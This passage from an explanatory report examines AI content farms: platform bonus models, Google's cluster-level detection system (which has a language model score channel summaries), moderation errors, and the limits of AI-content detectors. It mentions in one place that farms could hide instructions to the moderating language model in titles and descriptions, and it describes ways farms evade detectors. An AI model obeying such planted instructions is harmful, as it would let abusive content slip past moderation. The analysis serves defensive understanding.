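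The platform pays a fixed bonus to any item that earns more than a threshold. Chaimanowong proves that no such bonus can restore the ideal mix of content unless the generator's output already matches it exactly. In the ideal mix every item earns the same, so either all items get the bonus or none do. Working by hand then has no advantage, so creators switch to the generator to save the cost.

Suppose half of consumers want pictures of dogs on beaches and half want dogs in snow, but 80% of the generator's pictures show beaches. Suppose also, as in Chaimanowong's examples, that making a picture by hand costs as much as it would earn in a balanced market. Without a bonus, everyone uses the generator, so 80% of all the pictures show beaches. Each snow picture then earns twice as much as a beach picture, but the profit from making one by hand is still less than the average profit from using the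 generator, which is free.

A bonus can bring the mix as close to half and half as the platform likes. It can't make the split exactly even, because a revenue threshold can separate the two kinds of picture only while snow pictures are slightly scarcer and so earn slightly more.

The proof doesn't cover payments that depend on something other than revenue. In the dog example, a bonus paid only for snow pictures, equal to 1.25 times the cost of handwork, could restore the mix of pictures exactly. But AI would still make 62.5% of them, because all the beach creators and a quarter of the snow creators would use the generator. The platform would also have to know which kinds of picture the generator underproduces, which Chaimanowong argues is as hard as detecting AI content.

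Paying bonuses to restore the balance might not be worth the money. The flood of beach pictures reduces total revenue by only 5%. If the platform keeps 85% of revenue, as in Chaimanowong's example, restoring the balance would gain it about 4.4% of total revenue and cost it about 9.4% in bonuses. Chaimanowong finds that with a generator this good, the platform earns most by paying no bonuses and letting everyone use AI.

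Bonuses work better when the generator performs poorly. In a simulation with a badly trained generator, a bonus raised the platform's profit by about 3%, though a more generous threshold eliminated most of the gain. Chaimanowong also ran ten rounds in which each new generator learned from the previous round's content. Without bonuses, the content drifted towards a middle ground that few consumers wanted. The best bonus tested raised total profit over the ten rounds by nearly 8%.

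If the bonus is too large, the model has no equilibrium. Creators crowd into a kind of content until its revenue falls below the threshold, then abandon it. Chaimanowong expects random variation in earnings to smooth out these swings on a real platform.

The numbers may not apply to real platforms. The examples assume the platform keeps 85% or 90% of revenue, while Chaimanowong puts the usual commission at companies like Meta and YouTube at 30% to 45%. The paper's proof that a revenue bonus is among the best possible schemes doesn't cover these examples, because the proof requires a commission of at most two-thirds given their other settings.

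The model's most important omission for content farms is volume. Each creator makes one item, so nobody can post thousands and collect a bonus whenever one happens to pass the threshold. The model also leaves out fake engagement, although Michael Smith's bots could have pushed songs over a revenue threshold as easily as they collected royalties. It treats AI-generated items as equal in quality to human ones, so the only harm from AI is a poor mix of items. That simplification seems reasonable for stock pictures but not for fake doctors selling supplements.

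### Platforms on both sides

*Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how, by August 2026, most large social platforms had put some limit on AI content while still encouraging people to use AI. Snapchat said it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. Pinterest let users reduce the amount of AI content they saw, and LinkedIn let them report AI slop in comments. YouTube restricted payments for AI-generated copies of other creators' work. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, had named managing slop a priority for 2026.

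Meta, which owns Instagram, built AI tools that let people remix other users' posts and generate images of other users by mentioning their profiles. Both tools created problems, and Instagram gave people a way to opt out of the remixes and withdrew the image feature.

The companies say these tools help legitimate creators, and some creators do benefit. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, uses the song generator Suno to turn her words into R&B songs performed by an avatar called Xania Monet. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that the songs reached the Billboard charts and led to a multimillion-dollar record deal. A ban on AI music would have excluded her as well as the content farms.

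A platform with its own generator may also have a financial reason to look after human creators. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) model a platform whose generator learns from work that creators agree to share in return for part of the AI revenue. They assume, rather than show, that users come to the platform for the human work, so driving creators away would hurt the platform too.

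In the model, a small cut of the revenue may be enough to persuade the least productive creator to share content. This improves the generator and leaves the other creators with less to gain by holding out, so more of them share. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this cascade to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice can leave everyone worse off.

Critics argue that engagement revenue weakens enforcement. A platform that removes a popular AI video loses the advertising income immediately, while any benefit from happier users comes later and is hard to measure. In music, other musicians bear most of the loss, because Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties in proportion to streams. A fake song with 1% of the streams takes 1% of the royalties from other musicians and nothing from the service. In February 2026, artists' groups from several countries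 complained in an open letter, "Say No To Suno", that AI content dilutes the royalties of the musicians it imitates.

None of this proves that any company has deliberately held back on enforcement. Platforms do have a conflict of interest, but it is probably strongest over popular content that is low-quality but not fraudulent, because scams and fake streams also drive away advertisers and damage a platform's reputation. If Immorlica and colleagues are right about engagement ranking, platforms could also be lenient enough to harm their own interests.

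### Do users want it?

Surveys suggest that most people don't want AI content, at least in music. Michigan Public reports that Luminate, an entertainment research company, found that net interest in AI-made music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. A negative figure means more people felt uncomfortable with it than comfortable. Interest fell especially sharply among younger listeners, but about a third of respondents were indifferent.

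Listening figures support the same conclusion. Deezer reported in 2026 that AI-generated tracks made up about 44% of daily uploads but less than 3% of streams, and that most of those streams were fraudulent. Genuine listening to AI music was therefore below 1.5% of all streams. That is very little, although the gap between uploads and streams exaggerates how unpopular the music is, because the uploads are all new while the streams include decades of older songs.

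Video is harder to judge because a view shows only that somebody watched. Channels full of AI-generated material have attracted billions of views, and some viewers must have enjoyed what they saw, but many may not have known it was AI-generated. Small children, the audience for channels such as JoJo Funland, are unlikely to know or care.

Hutchinson concludes from the new restrictions that platforms overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI. That is plausible, but the platforms could also have acted to please advertisers or avoid lawsuits. Pinterest's setting could provide better evidence than surveys or view counts, because people who use it know what they are choosing. But it would understate how many people dislike AI content, because most users never change their settings.

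## How do platforms find and remove content farms?

Platforms find many farms by looking for accounts that behave alike. A farm can cheaply make every video different, but making every account look like a different person is harder. Judging groups of related accounts together, instead of one item at a time, is called cluster-level detection. The best-documented example is Google's Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS), which Mathur and colleagues described in 2026. They don't name the video platform it protects, but Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* concludes that YouTube "appears to be using" it, which is a fairly safe inference since Google owns YouTube.

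### From suspicious cluster to removal

S-CTS first looks for accounts that the same person or script probably controls, such as four channels on which one operator posts AI-voiced stories about unfaithful spouses. It examines how accounts use Google's programming interfaces, when they are active, and the metadata left by generative AI tools. *The Synthetic Gap*, a companion paper, gives the example of a group whose channels all have the same operating system version and upload within the same five seconds.

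A separate classifier scores the content for signs of synthetic production. It compares visual features and script embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so two versions of a story get similar numbers even if they share few words. A group becomes a candidate for removal only if its accounts seem related and post similar synthetic material. A company that runs four channels of ordinary interviews would meet only the first condition.

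The system then writes a short summary of each channel based on its video frames, audio, transcripts, recurring title words, upload rate and how soon it first uploaded after being created. For one of the four story channels, the summary might list 40 narrated stories a day, a first upload within two minutes of the channel's creation and repeated use of one plot. Mathur and colleagues chose not to rely on visual flaws such as badly drawn hands, so a better video generator doesn't automatically help a farm.

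A large language model reads the summary and scores the channel. If the score is above a high threshold, the system acts automatically. It approves channels that look clearly legitimate, and human reviewers decide the cases in between. S-CTS collects signals over a fixed period before it decides, which gives the model more evidence but also the farm more time to earn money. The model's decisions expire periodically so the platform doesn't keep acting on old data.

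Reading a paragraph takes much less computation than processing hours of video. But the farm writes some of the material that goes into the paragraph, including titles and descriptions, and an operator could try to hide instructions to the language model there. Mathur and colleagues don't discuss this risk.

### Keeping up with new formats

A platform that takes a month to recognise a new format gives farms a month to profit from it. Google's engineers call the delay between a new kind of attack and the countermeasure the "synthetic gap". Suppose a format costs $500 to develop and earns $100 a day until the platform recognises it. It earns $3,000 if the gap is 30 days, but only $300 if the gap is 3 days, which leaves the farm with a $200 loss.

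S-CTS uses two techniques to shorten this delay. The first, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is a cheap way to retrain a language model. The model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices, and ordinary retraining can change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it, made by multiplying two much thinner matrices, B and A:

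W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The number 8 is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be. Mathur and colleagues don't report the rank they used.

Training so few numbers takes less memory and computation. The correction is small enough that a platform can keep a different one for each kind of abuse. *Protect* (2025) describes a safety filter for companies' language models that uses separate corrections for toxicity, sexism, data privacy and prompt injection.

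The other technique, automatic prompt optimisation, changes only the model's written instructions. Typically, software tries several versions of the instructions on examples that people have labelled, keeps the best one and generates variations of it. This is much like the trial and error that farms use.

For example, a classifier instructed to look for channels that "repeat the same story" might miss a farm that changes the plot but always ends with a judge humiliating a rude landlord. The platform could add that ending to the instructions and use them the same day, without retraining the classifier.

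Neither technique helps until someone notices the new format and labels some examples. Mathur and colleagues expect to need far fewer labels than a conventional classifier would. But they had little labelled data on abuse made with the latest video generators, such as Sora and Kling, so it is still a hypothesis that their system can adapt quickly to a new generator. They also warn that LoRA can preserve biases in the original model.

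Google's companion system, the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE), is meant to help find content farms. One AI agent investigates how the channels in a suspicious group are connected, another looks at their behaviour, and a third examines their content. A fourth agent checks their findings and reaches a verdict. The content agent also looks for material that violates the "spirit" of a policy, because farms adjust their videos to stay within its wording. The engineers plan to use agreement with human analysts as one measure of the system, but they haven't published results for it.

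Specialists outside Google expect the delay to shrink eventually. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 43 experts on problems such as scams and election integrity, who expected generative AI to help attackers first and strengthen defences later. They weren't discussing content farms specifically, and their forecast could be wrong even for scams.

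### How well does it work?

In an earlier abstract, Mathur and colleagues reported that S-CTS had terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months, an average of 2.6 channels per cluster. If every cluster had at least two channels, at least 20,000 were pairs. Either most of the farms were small, or the system found only fragments of larger ones.

The full text that Google posted omits both counts. A revised abstract by Mathur and colleagues instead describes an evaluation on 16,250 candidate channels a week, with a false-positive rate below 0.05%. It also drops the statement that a major platform had deployed the system. All three listings of the paper on Google Research's *Abhinav Mathur* page carried the revised abstract in December 2026. The engineers could have removed the counts for confidentiality or other reasons, so the omission doesn't show that the counts were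 wrong, but outsiders can't check them.

According to the revised abstract, the system handles 74% of channels automatically and saves more than 1,100 hours of review a week. That is about five and a half minutes per channel, a plausible time for a human review. The total equals the work of about 27 full-time reviewers, a modest saving for a company of Google's size.

The full text gives these test results for the language model's automatic decisions:

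| Material | Decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual material | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual material | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore, child safety | Approval | 72% | 95% |

Mathur and colleagues put the precision of automatic enforcement at 92% to 95% overall. For approvals, precision is the share of approved channels that deserved approval. It was 72% in the shock-and-gore test, so 28% of the automatic approvals were mistakes. In normal operation, approved channels skip human review. A high bar for removal protects legitimate creators but doesn't prevent mistaken approvals.

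Mathur and colleagues also report that under 1% of decisions were overturned. The error rate could be higher, because people may not appeal and reviewers may reject valid appeals. If 5% to 8% of the 130,000 terminations had been mistakes, Google would have wrongly removed 6,500 to 10,400 channels. An overturn rate of 1% would have restored only 1,300 of them.

The real number of mistakes could be much lower, because the precision figures describe the language model's part of the system, and requiring a channel to belong to a suspicious cluster should prevent many errors. The false-positive rate also seems to describe something else. At 95% precision and 83% recall, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would mean that only about 1% of the channels were violators, which is hard to believe if the system had already picked them out as suspicious.

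### Why judge accounts together?

When a platform removes linked accounts together, the farm loses far more than the cost of a blocked video. In the earlier break-even model with $4 accounts, if a farm loses 2.6 accounts at once, the average size of an S-CTS cluster, its break-even removal rate falls from 1.23% of uploads to 0.47%.

Comparing accounts also reveals evidence that no single video contains. If two unrelated channels each upload once a day at a random time, they will upload within five seconds of each other about one day in 8,640. The chance of this happening two days in a row is about one in 75 million. But a platform with a million such channels has 500 billion pairs, so about 6,700 pairs would match on both days by chance. A few more days of records would rule out nearly all of them. In practice, unrelated channels match more often than this, because many honest creators use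 software that publishes exactly on the hour.

To avoid detection, a farm has to give each account its own device, internet connection, schedule and scripts. Generative AI makes new scripts almost free, but it doesn't make phones or internet connections much cheaper. The operator also gives up the savings from shared templates. By contrast, avoiding an item-level classifier may require only another batch of videos.

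A farm whose accounts were isolated from one another would escape cluster-level detection. *The Synthetic Gap* acknowledges that signals of coordination "often have recall gaps". A farm with one very productive channel could also escape, because it has no cluster to find. JoJo Funland's 50 videos a day would look unusual, but S-CTS mainly targets coordinated groups.

People who independently copy a format pose a different problem. The TikTok creators who sold Rosabella's supplements used similar scripts but presumably didn't share devices. A system that required evidence of shared infrastructure would miss them, while one that relied on similarities between videos might treat hundreds of separate people as a single operation.

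### Cutting off the money

Payment rules can apply to farms with only one channel. YouTube's July 2026 guidance lists three groups of content it won't pay for. One group, "generic or repetitive" content, includes videos that keep putting characters in the same situation with the same outcome. Another, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, includes repeated scenes of animals in exaggerated distress and realistic footage of a celebrity death that never happened. According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube explains what can stop a channel getting paid*, Halprin said that channels that rely heavily on such videos can lose payments even if they don't use AI.

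The remaining group is AI personas that give advice on sensitive topics, such as an AI "doctor" recommending remedies. The rule on these personas doesn't apply to a human actor reading an AI-written script, although such a channel could still lose payments for being repetitive. It also does little to stop a farm that sells supplements, since its income comes from buyers rather than YouTube.

A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the guidance was "not a new policy". YouTube had already refused to pay for mass-produced and repetitive videos, which it classed as "inauthentic content". The guidance added detail, which helps honest creators but also farms. For example, YouTube now explains that a series can reuse its characters if each video has a distinct storyline, which a farm can easily get from a language model.

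Enforcement is harder for farms to plan around. YouTube's reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and the videos that account for most of its watch time. A farm would have to improve the videos people watch, because adding a few good videos to thousands of bad ones wouldn't satisfy the reviewers.

YouTube can also withhold money that a channel has already earned. A farm that makes $100 a day and has a month's income waiting for payment could lose $3,000, far more than the price of a new account. Owners who lose payments may not use other channels to get around the penalty, and YouTube can terminate all their channels if they try. This deters owners only to the extent that YouTube can link their channels to each other.

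Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that YouTube began excluding fully AI-generated songs from its subscription payouts in December 2026. The songs could still earn ordinary advertising revenue if they met YouTube's originality rules, according to Kotzer (2026) in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*. Tidal, a smaller music service, had announced a ban on all AI-generated tracks a week earlier.

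Hutchinson notes that YouTube's rule raises questions about where it draws the line. Because the rule uses the word "fully", farms could try to evade it by adding a small human contribution to each song. If YouTube accepted a few seconds of humming, farms could comply with little effort. If it required much more, it could exclude musicians who use AI for part of their work.

### Help from viewers and journalists

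Platforms can also ask people what they think of a video. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, YouTube was testing a survey that asked viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. This could help YouTube identify videos that people watch but don't value.

However, viewers may mistake human work for AI, and some critics worry that Google will use the viewers' ratings to train its own video models. The ratings could be used to train a classifier to recognise slop or a generator to make videos that don't look like it.

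LinkedIn lets users report AI slop in comments. Reports require little work from the platform and can reveal new formats before a classifier has learned to detect them. But the people who file reports aren't a random sample of users, and some may report in bad faith.

Gil Duran, a journalist who hosts a podcast critical of Silicon Valley, claims that false complaints nearly destroyed his YouTube channel. In *YouTube Moves to Ban Nerd Reich Podcast*, Duran (2026) wrote that YouTube had announced it would delete the channel after weeks of almost daily complaints. He had previously used the site for a year and a half without problems.

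This is only Duran's side of the story, and the complaints may not have been about AI. But a farm with hundreds of accounts could use the same tactic against its competitors. A platform could make this harder by giving more weight to users whose earlier reports were correct.

Journalists also find content farms. YouTube terminated 20 ghost-creator channels only after Semafor exposed the network, although the company could evidently find related channels once it looked. Its automated systems had either missed the network or detected it with too little confidence to trigger action.

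Investigations like this can uncover farms that use human presenters, which are hard for automated systems to recognise. But there are far too few investigations to replace those systems. Based on the count in Google's earlier abstract, S-CTS removed an average of 20 channels every 40 minutes. Journalists' findings may be more useful as examples for retraining a classifier than for removing farms one network at a time.

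### Creators caught by mistake

Some creators object that these defences penalise people who aren't running farms. Constantin reported that YouTube's crackdown had hurt "faceless" creators, who make their own videos but don't appear on camera. They believe the site now favours people who show their faces. Outsiders can't easily test this, because a channel can lose views for many reasons.

YouTube's written rules partly support the complaint. They treat appearing on camera as evidence of originality, though they don't require it. A creator who reuses material can earn money if they are visible in the video or explain what they added. A whole channel can lose payments if reviewers can't clearly tell who made its videos. Faceless creators therefore have to prove their authorship in some other way, while Chan's network could hire someone to appear on camera for $26 a video.

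YouTube says publicly that its rules haven't changed. Its spokesperson told Tubefilter that the July guidance was meant to give creators "more actionable feedback" when they broke the rules. The guidance also explicitly allows creators to use AI for tasks such as editing scripts. This answers the claim that YouTube has banned AI or faceless videos, but it doesn't address the complaint that it applies its rules to the wrong people.

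YouTube has admitted at least one such mistake. The disease ALS has left Bradford Smith paralysed and unable to speak, so he narrates his videos with an AI copy of his voice from before he became ill. The Japanese technology site すまほん!! reports in *ALSで失った声をAIで再現したYouTuber、グーグルが「不快なコンテンツ」として収益停止。* (2026) that YouTube stopped paying him on November 26, 2026, for "unsatisfying or off-putting content". Smith protested on X, where YouTube's support account first told him to wait up to 14 days for a decision on his appeal. YouTube restored his payments the next day and apologised.

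Smith is well known as the third person to receive a Neuralink brain implant, and the publicity may have sped up the decision. A creator with no audience outside YouTube might have waited the full two weeks.

Other cases are less clear. *Why is YouTube demonetizing so many cop watchers?* (Graham and Janis, 2026) quotes people who film the police, who said in September 2026 that they had suddenly lost payments. Some had more than a million subscribers. Videos of police encounters often follow a similar pattern, so a rule against repetitive content could easily catch them, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

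Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months* (2026) raises the concern that cluster-level detection could harm legitimate companies and creators with several channels. Mathur and colleagues argue that focusing on coordinated groups protects individuals who experiment with AI, which seems right for someone with a single channel. But a broadcaster might use the same staff, computers and templates for channels in ten languages. If it started dubbing them with AI voices, it would have both related accounts and similar synthetic content.

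Linking accounts can also spread a penalty too far. In 2025, YouTube banned a creator's channel because of a comment they had written from another account at the age of 13, according to *YouTube apologizes for banning creator’s channel over comment they wrote at 13-years-old* (Gwilliam, 2025). YouTube later restored the channel and apologised. Both accounts belonged to the same person, so linking accounts more accurately wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

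Platforms could reduce the damage from mistakes by using penalties that are easier to reverse. Holding a channel's earnings while a person reviews the case is less drastic than deleting the channel, and the platform can release the money if it was wrong. But YouTube's investigations can delay payments by up to 90 days, which is a long time for someone who relies on their channel to pay the rent.

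## Can AI-made content still be told apart from human work?

Software can recognise most AI-written text with very few false alarms, but it does much worse on images and videos, especially those from unfamiliar generators. Even with a perfect detector, a platform would still have to decide whether an item is spam.

Plenty of AI-made content isn't spam. American newspapers often publish AI-written text without telling readers, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Spam and deception don't require AI either. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected images that had circulated as evidence for claims about public events, and they had to separate fabricated images from genuine photographs shared with false stories.

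Suppose 30% of a platform's uploads are AI-made, and farms, which always use AI, account for 2% of all uploads. If the platform used a perfect AI detector as a spam filter, 93% of the items it flagged would be false positives. An AI detector is therefore useful mainly as one piece of evidence among several, as in Google's S-CTS, which also requires signs that accounts are related.

### A limit on every detector

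Some researchers have argued that detection will fail as generators get better at imitating people. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version of this argument, a theorem that sets an upper limit on how well any detector can perform.

The theorem measures a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen AI item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

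The limit on detection depends on how much human and machine output overlap. If 60% of machine posts but only 10% of human posts contain a certain phrase, the difference for that set of posts is 0.5. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest such difference across all possible sets of texts. It is 0 if humans and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if their outputs never overlap.

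A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags. Its recall is the share of machine texts in that set, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts. The difference between the two can't exceed TV, so

recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

Recall also can't exceed 1. On the graph, the best possible curve therefore starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from the whole square, which has an area of 1, gives the theorem:

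AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is barely better than guessing.

For a platform, the limit on recall matters more than the AUROC. If it tolerates false positives on 1% of human items, it can catch at most 51% of AI items when TV is 0.5, and at most 11% when TV is 0.1. Catching 90% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

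The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish the value of TV for any real generator. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would lower TV. They supported this with experiments on small models, including four sizes of GPT-2, where the larger models came closer to human text. Nobody can measure TV directly for long texts, because there are too many possible texts to count how often each one occurs.

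### Many posts from one account

The theorem applies to whatever the detector judges at one time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a platform can often look at many posts from the same source, and that a small difference becomes obvious across enough posts.

Suppose 30% of human posts and 40% of machine posts have some feature, such as ending with a question. Checking a single post for the feature would reveal very little about who wrote it. But out of 1,000 posts, a human would write about 300 with the feature and a machine about 400. Chance would rarely move either total by more than 40, so a platform could use 350 as the cutoff and almost always be right.

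If the difference is δ and the platform counts n independent posts, Chakraborty and colleagues show that the false-positive rate and the share of machine accounts missed are each at most

e^(−nδ²/2).

To bring both below 1%, the platform needs about 9.2/δ² posts. Using the most revealing set of texts, where δ equals TV, gives these figures:

| TV for one post | Best AUROC on one post | Most AI posts caught at 1% false positives | Posts that suffice for 1% errors |
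|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 37 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% | 230 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 920 |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 2% | 92,000 |

Each time the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-made posts halves, the platform needs four times as many posts to tell them apart. Cutting both error rates from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number needed. These counts are upper limits, so the best possible test could need fewer.

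This is a strong reason to judge accounts instead of single posts. At a total variation distance of 0.1, a channel that uploads 50 videos a day, as JoJo Funland has done, would supply enough evidence in 19 days, while a family that posts once a week would take almost 18 years. Farms need volume to make money, and that volume makes them easier to detect.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. Giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. The machine text came from GPT-2, which was already old, so the gain may differ for current models.

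Farms can weaken this defence in several ways. One is to make their money before the evidence accumulates. In the earlier break-even example, an account paid for itself after about 82 uploads. With that many posts, the formula guarantees error rates below 1% only if TV is at least 0.34.

Posts that depend on each other also provide less evidence. If a farm publishes 1,000 posts by making 100 near-copies of each of ten scripts, the platform has little more evidence than ten posts would provide. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, but detection then requires more samples. Near-copies are easy to spot by their similarity, however, so cluster-level detection could still catch a farm that escapes this test by repeating itself.

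A farm can also spread 1,000 posts over 1,000 accounts. The platform must then work out that the accounts belong together before it can combine the evidence. Mixing in human work also makes detection harder. If only one post in ten is AI-made, the average difference per post shrinks to a tenth, and the platform needs 100 times as many posts to detect it.

In their response, Sadasivan and colleagues noted that the sentences in a document are related, that a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times, and that people may edit what a bot posts.

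A more worrying problem is that the proof treats all human posts as draws from one known distribution, when real people differ from the average. If someone naturally ends 40% of their posts with a question, the test above would almost certainly classify them as a machine after 1,000 posts, and more posts would make the platform more confident in its mistake. This could be a serious risk for people writing in a second language, whose work some older detectors often flagged as AI.

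### AI-written text

AI-written text has so far remained detectable, despite the prediction that it would not. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

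The first step of the theorem implies that such a detector can exist only if TV is at least about 0.97. Ordinary AI text is therefore still very different from human text, at least in documents of several hundred words. One likely reason is that AI companies train their chatbots to write in a clear, agreeable style instead of reproducing the full variety of human writing.

One of the study's authors works at Pangram Labs, but outside tests support its findings. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models.

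A detector that wrongly flags none of 9,687 human-made items in a test could still plausibly have a true false-positive rate of 0.03%. At that rate, a platform that checked 100 million human posts a day would wrongly flag 30,000 of them.

Other detectors are much worse. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, trained classifiers in two ways that performed about equally well on familiar student essays. On unfamiliar essays, the classifiers trained one way wrongly flagged at least 91% of the human work, while the best classifier trained the other way wrongly flagged 0.66% and still caught 84% of the AI essays. A platform that tested only on familiar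 essays would have missed this difference.

The good results also come from text that nobody tried to disguise. When Epoch AI showed models five passages by one author and asked for something new in the same style, the detectors missed 10–18% of the AI text, and 24–29% in scientific writing. A farm could do the same at almost no cost by adding a few paragraphs to its prompt. Thorat and Caines found that small models' text became harder to detect after further training on writing from a particular field.

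Text that people and AI wrote together is harder to classify. The best model that Desai and colleagues tested recognised human drafts that AI had rewritten or polished 81% of the time. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much AI editing should count, since some of these drafts had changed by only about 2% of their words. Detectors sometimes give such text a "mixed" verdict, but treating that as proof of AI use is risky. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false-positive rate was about ten times higher when the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI.

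Good detectors can also disagree with each other. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two detectors disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. Nobody knows which was right, since newspapers rarely say how they produced an article.

Checking everything would be expensive. At list prices, Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $376 with Pangram and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model. The farm in the earlier example spent a tenth of a cent to make an item that earned 5 cents. Even with the cheaper option, at 2.7 cents per document, the platform would spend 27 times as much to check that item as the farm spent to make it. A large platform would presumably train a cheaper classifier for most items and save the expensive models for suspicious accounts.

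### Images, video and music

Image detectors do worse on images from new generators. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most scored close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve, since half the test images were real. Many of these detectors labelled nearly every image as real, and one, AIDE, recognised only 0.1% of the AI images.

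After training on 12,660 of the benchmark's images, AIDE's accuracy rose from 50% to 87%, and a new detector by Ding and colleagues reached 88.5%. But the detectors had been trained on examples from all 26 generators, so these scores don't measure how well they would detect images from a new one.

The new detector's 88.5% accuracy is still too low for automatic removal. It caught 87.3% of AI images but wrongly flagged 10.3% of real ones. If 2% of uploads were AI-made, only about 15% of the images it flagged would be AI-made. At the same 2% share, a text detector with 97% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate would be right about 99.5% of the texts it flagged.

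Images that have already spread online are even harder to tell apart. Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-made or edited images and 638 photographs. Ten specialised image detectors caught an average of 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose models did better, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs.

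Those figures are for pictures with any surrounding post cropped away. Most of the general-purpose models caught more AI images when they could see the text around the picture. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues compared the original post or screenshot with a version cropped to the picture. Cropping lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall from 62% to 34%, probably because captions and visible watermarks had helped it. A content farm writes its own captions and won't use them to warn that an image is AI-made.

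Results conflict on whether detectors can identify AI-generated video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) tested seven detectors on videos made by giving nine generators the first frame of a real clip and having them continue it. The detectors had scored AUROCs between 68% and 99% on earlier tests, but averaged between 44% and 57% on these videos, roughly the same as guessing. However, *EA-Swin* (2026) reports 97.4% accuracy on videos from generators that weren't in its detector's training data.

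There is a similar disagreement about images. The regularly updated detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) was almost perfect on 18 of 21 generators and reached 90.9% on heavily compressed Facebook images. The developers ran both tests themselves, and the success may depend on their choice of tests. The results suggest that regular updates can keep a detector useful, but a platform should test the detector on its own recent uploads before relying on these figures.

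Ordinary sharing can hide the evidence that a detector needs. When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of passing clips around on social media, the proportion of AI videos that specially trained models recognised fell from 46% to 1.4%. A platform has an advantage because it receives the file when someone first uploads it, but it loses that advantage if the farm downloads a clip from another site or compresses it on purpose.

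People aren't a reliable backup. Reviewers in the same study recognised 69% of clips from open-source generators and 53% of those from closed ones. They recognised only 41% of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator.

AI-music detectors do very well in controlled tests but can perform poorly on music from unfamiliar generators and after changes as simple as resampling the audio, according to the research reviewed in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026). Streaming services such as Deezer still use their own detectors.

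### Watermarks and signed records

A platform can look for provenance signals instead of accidental traces of AI. A provenance signal is a watermark or signed record deliberately added to show how an item was made.

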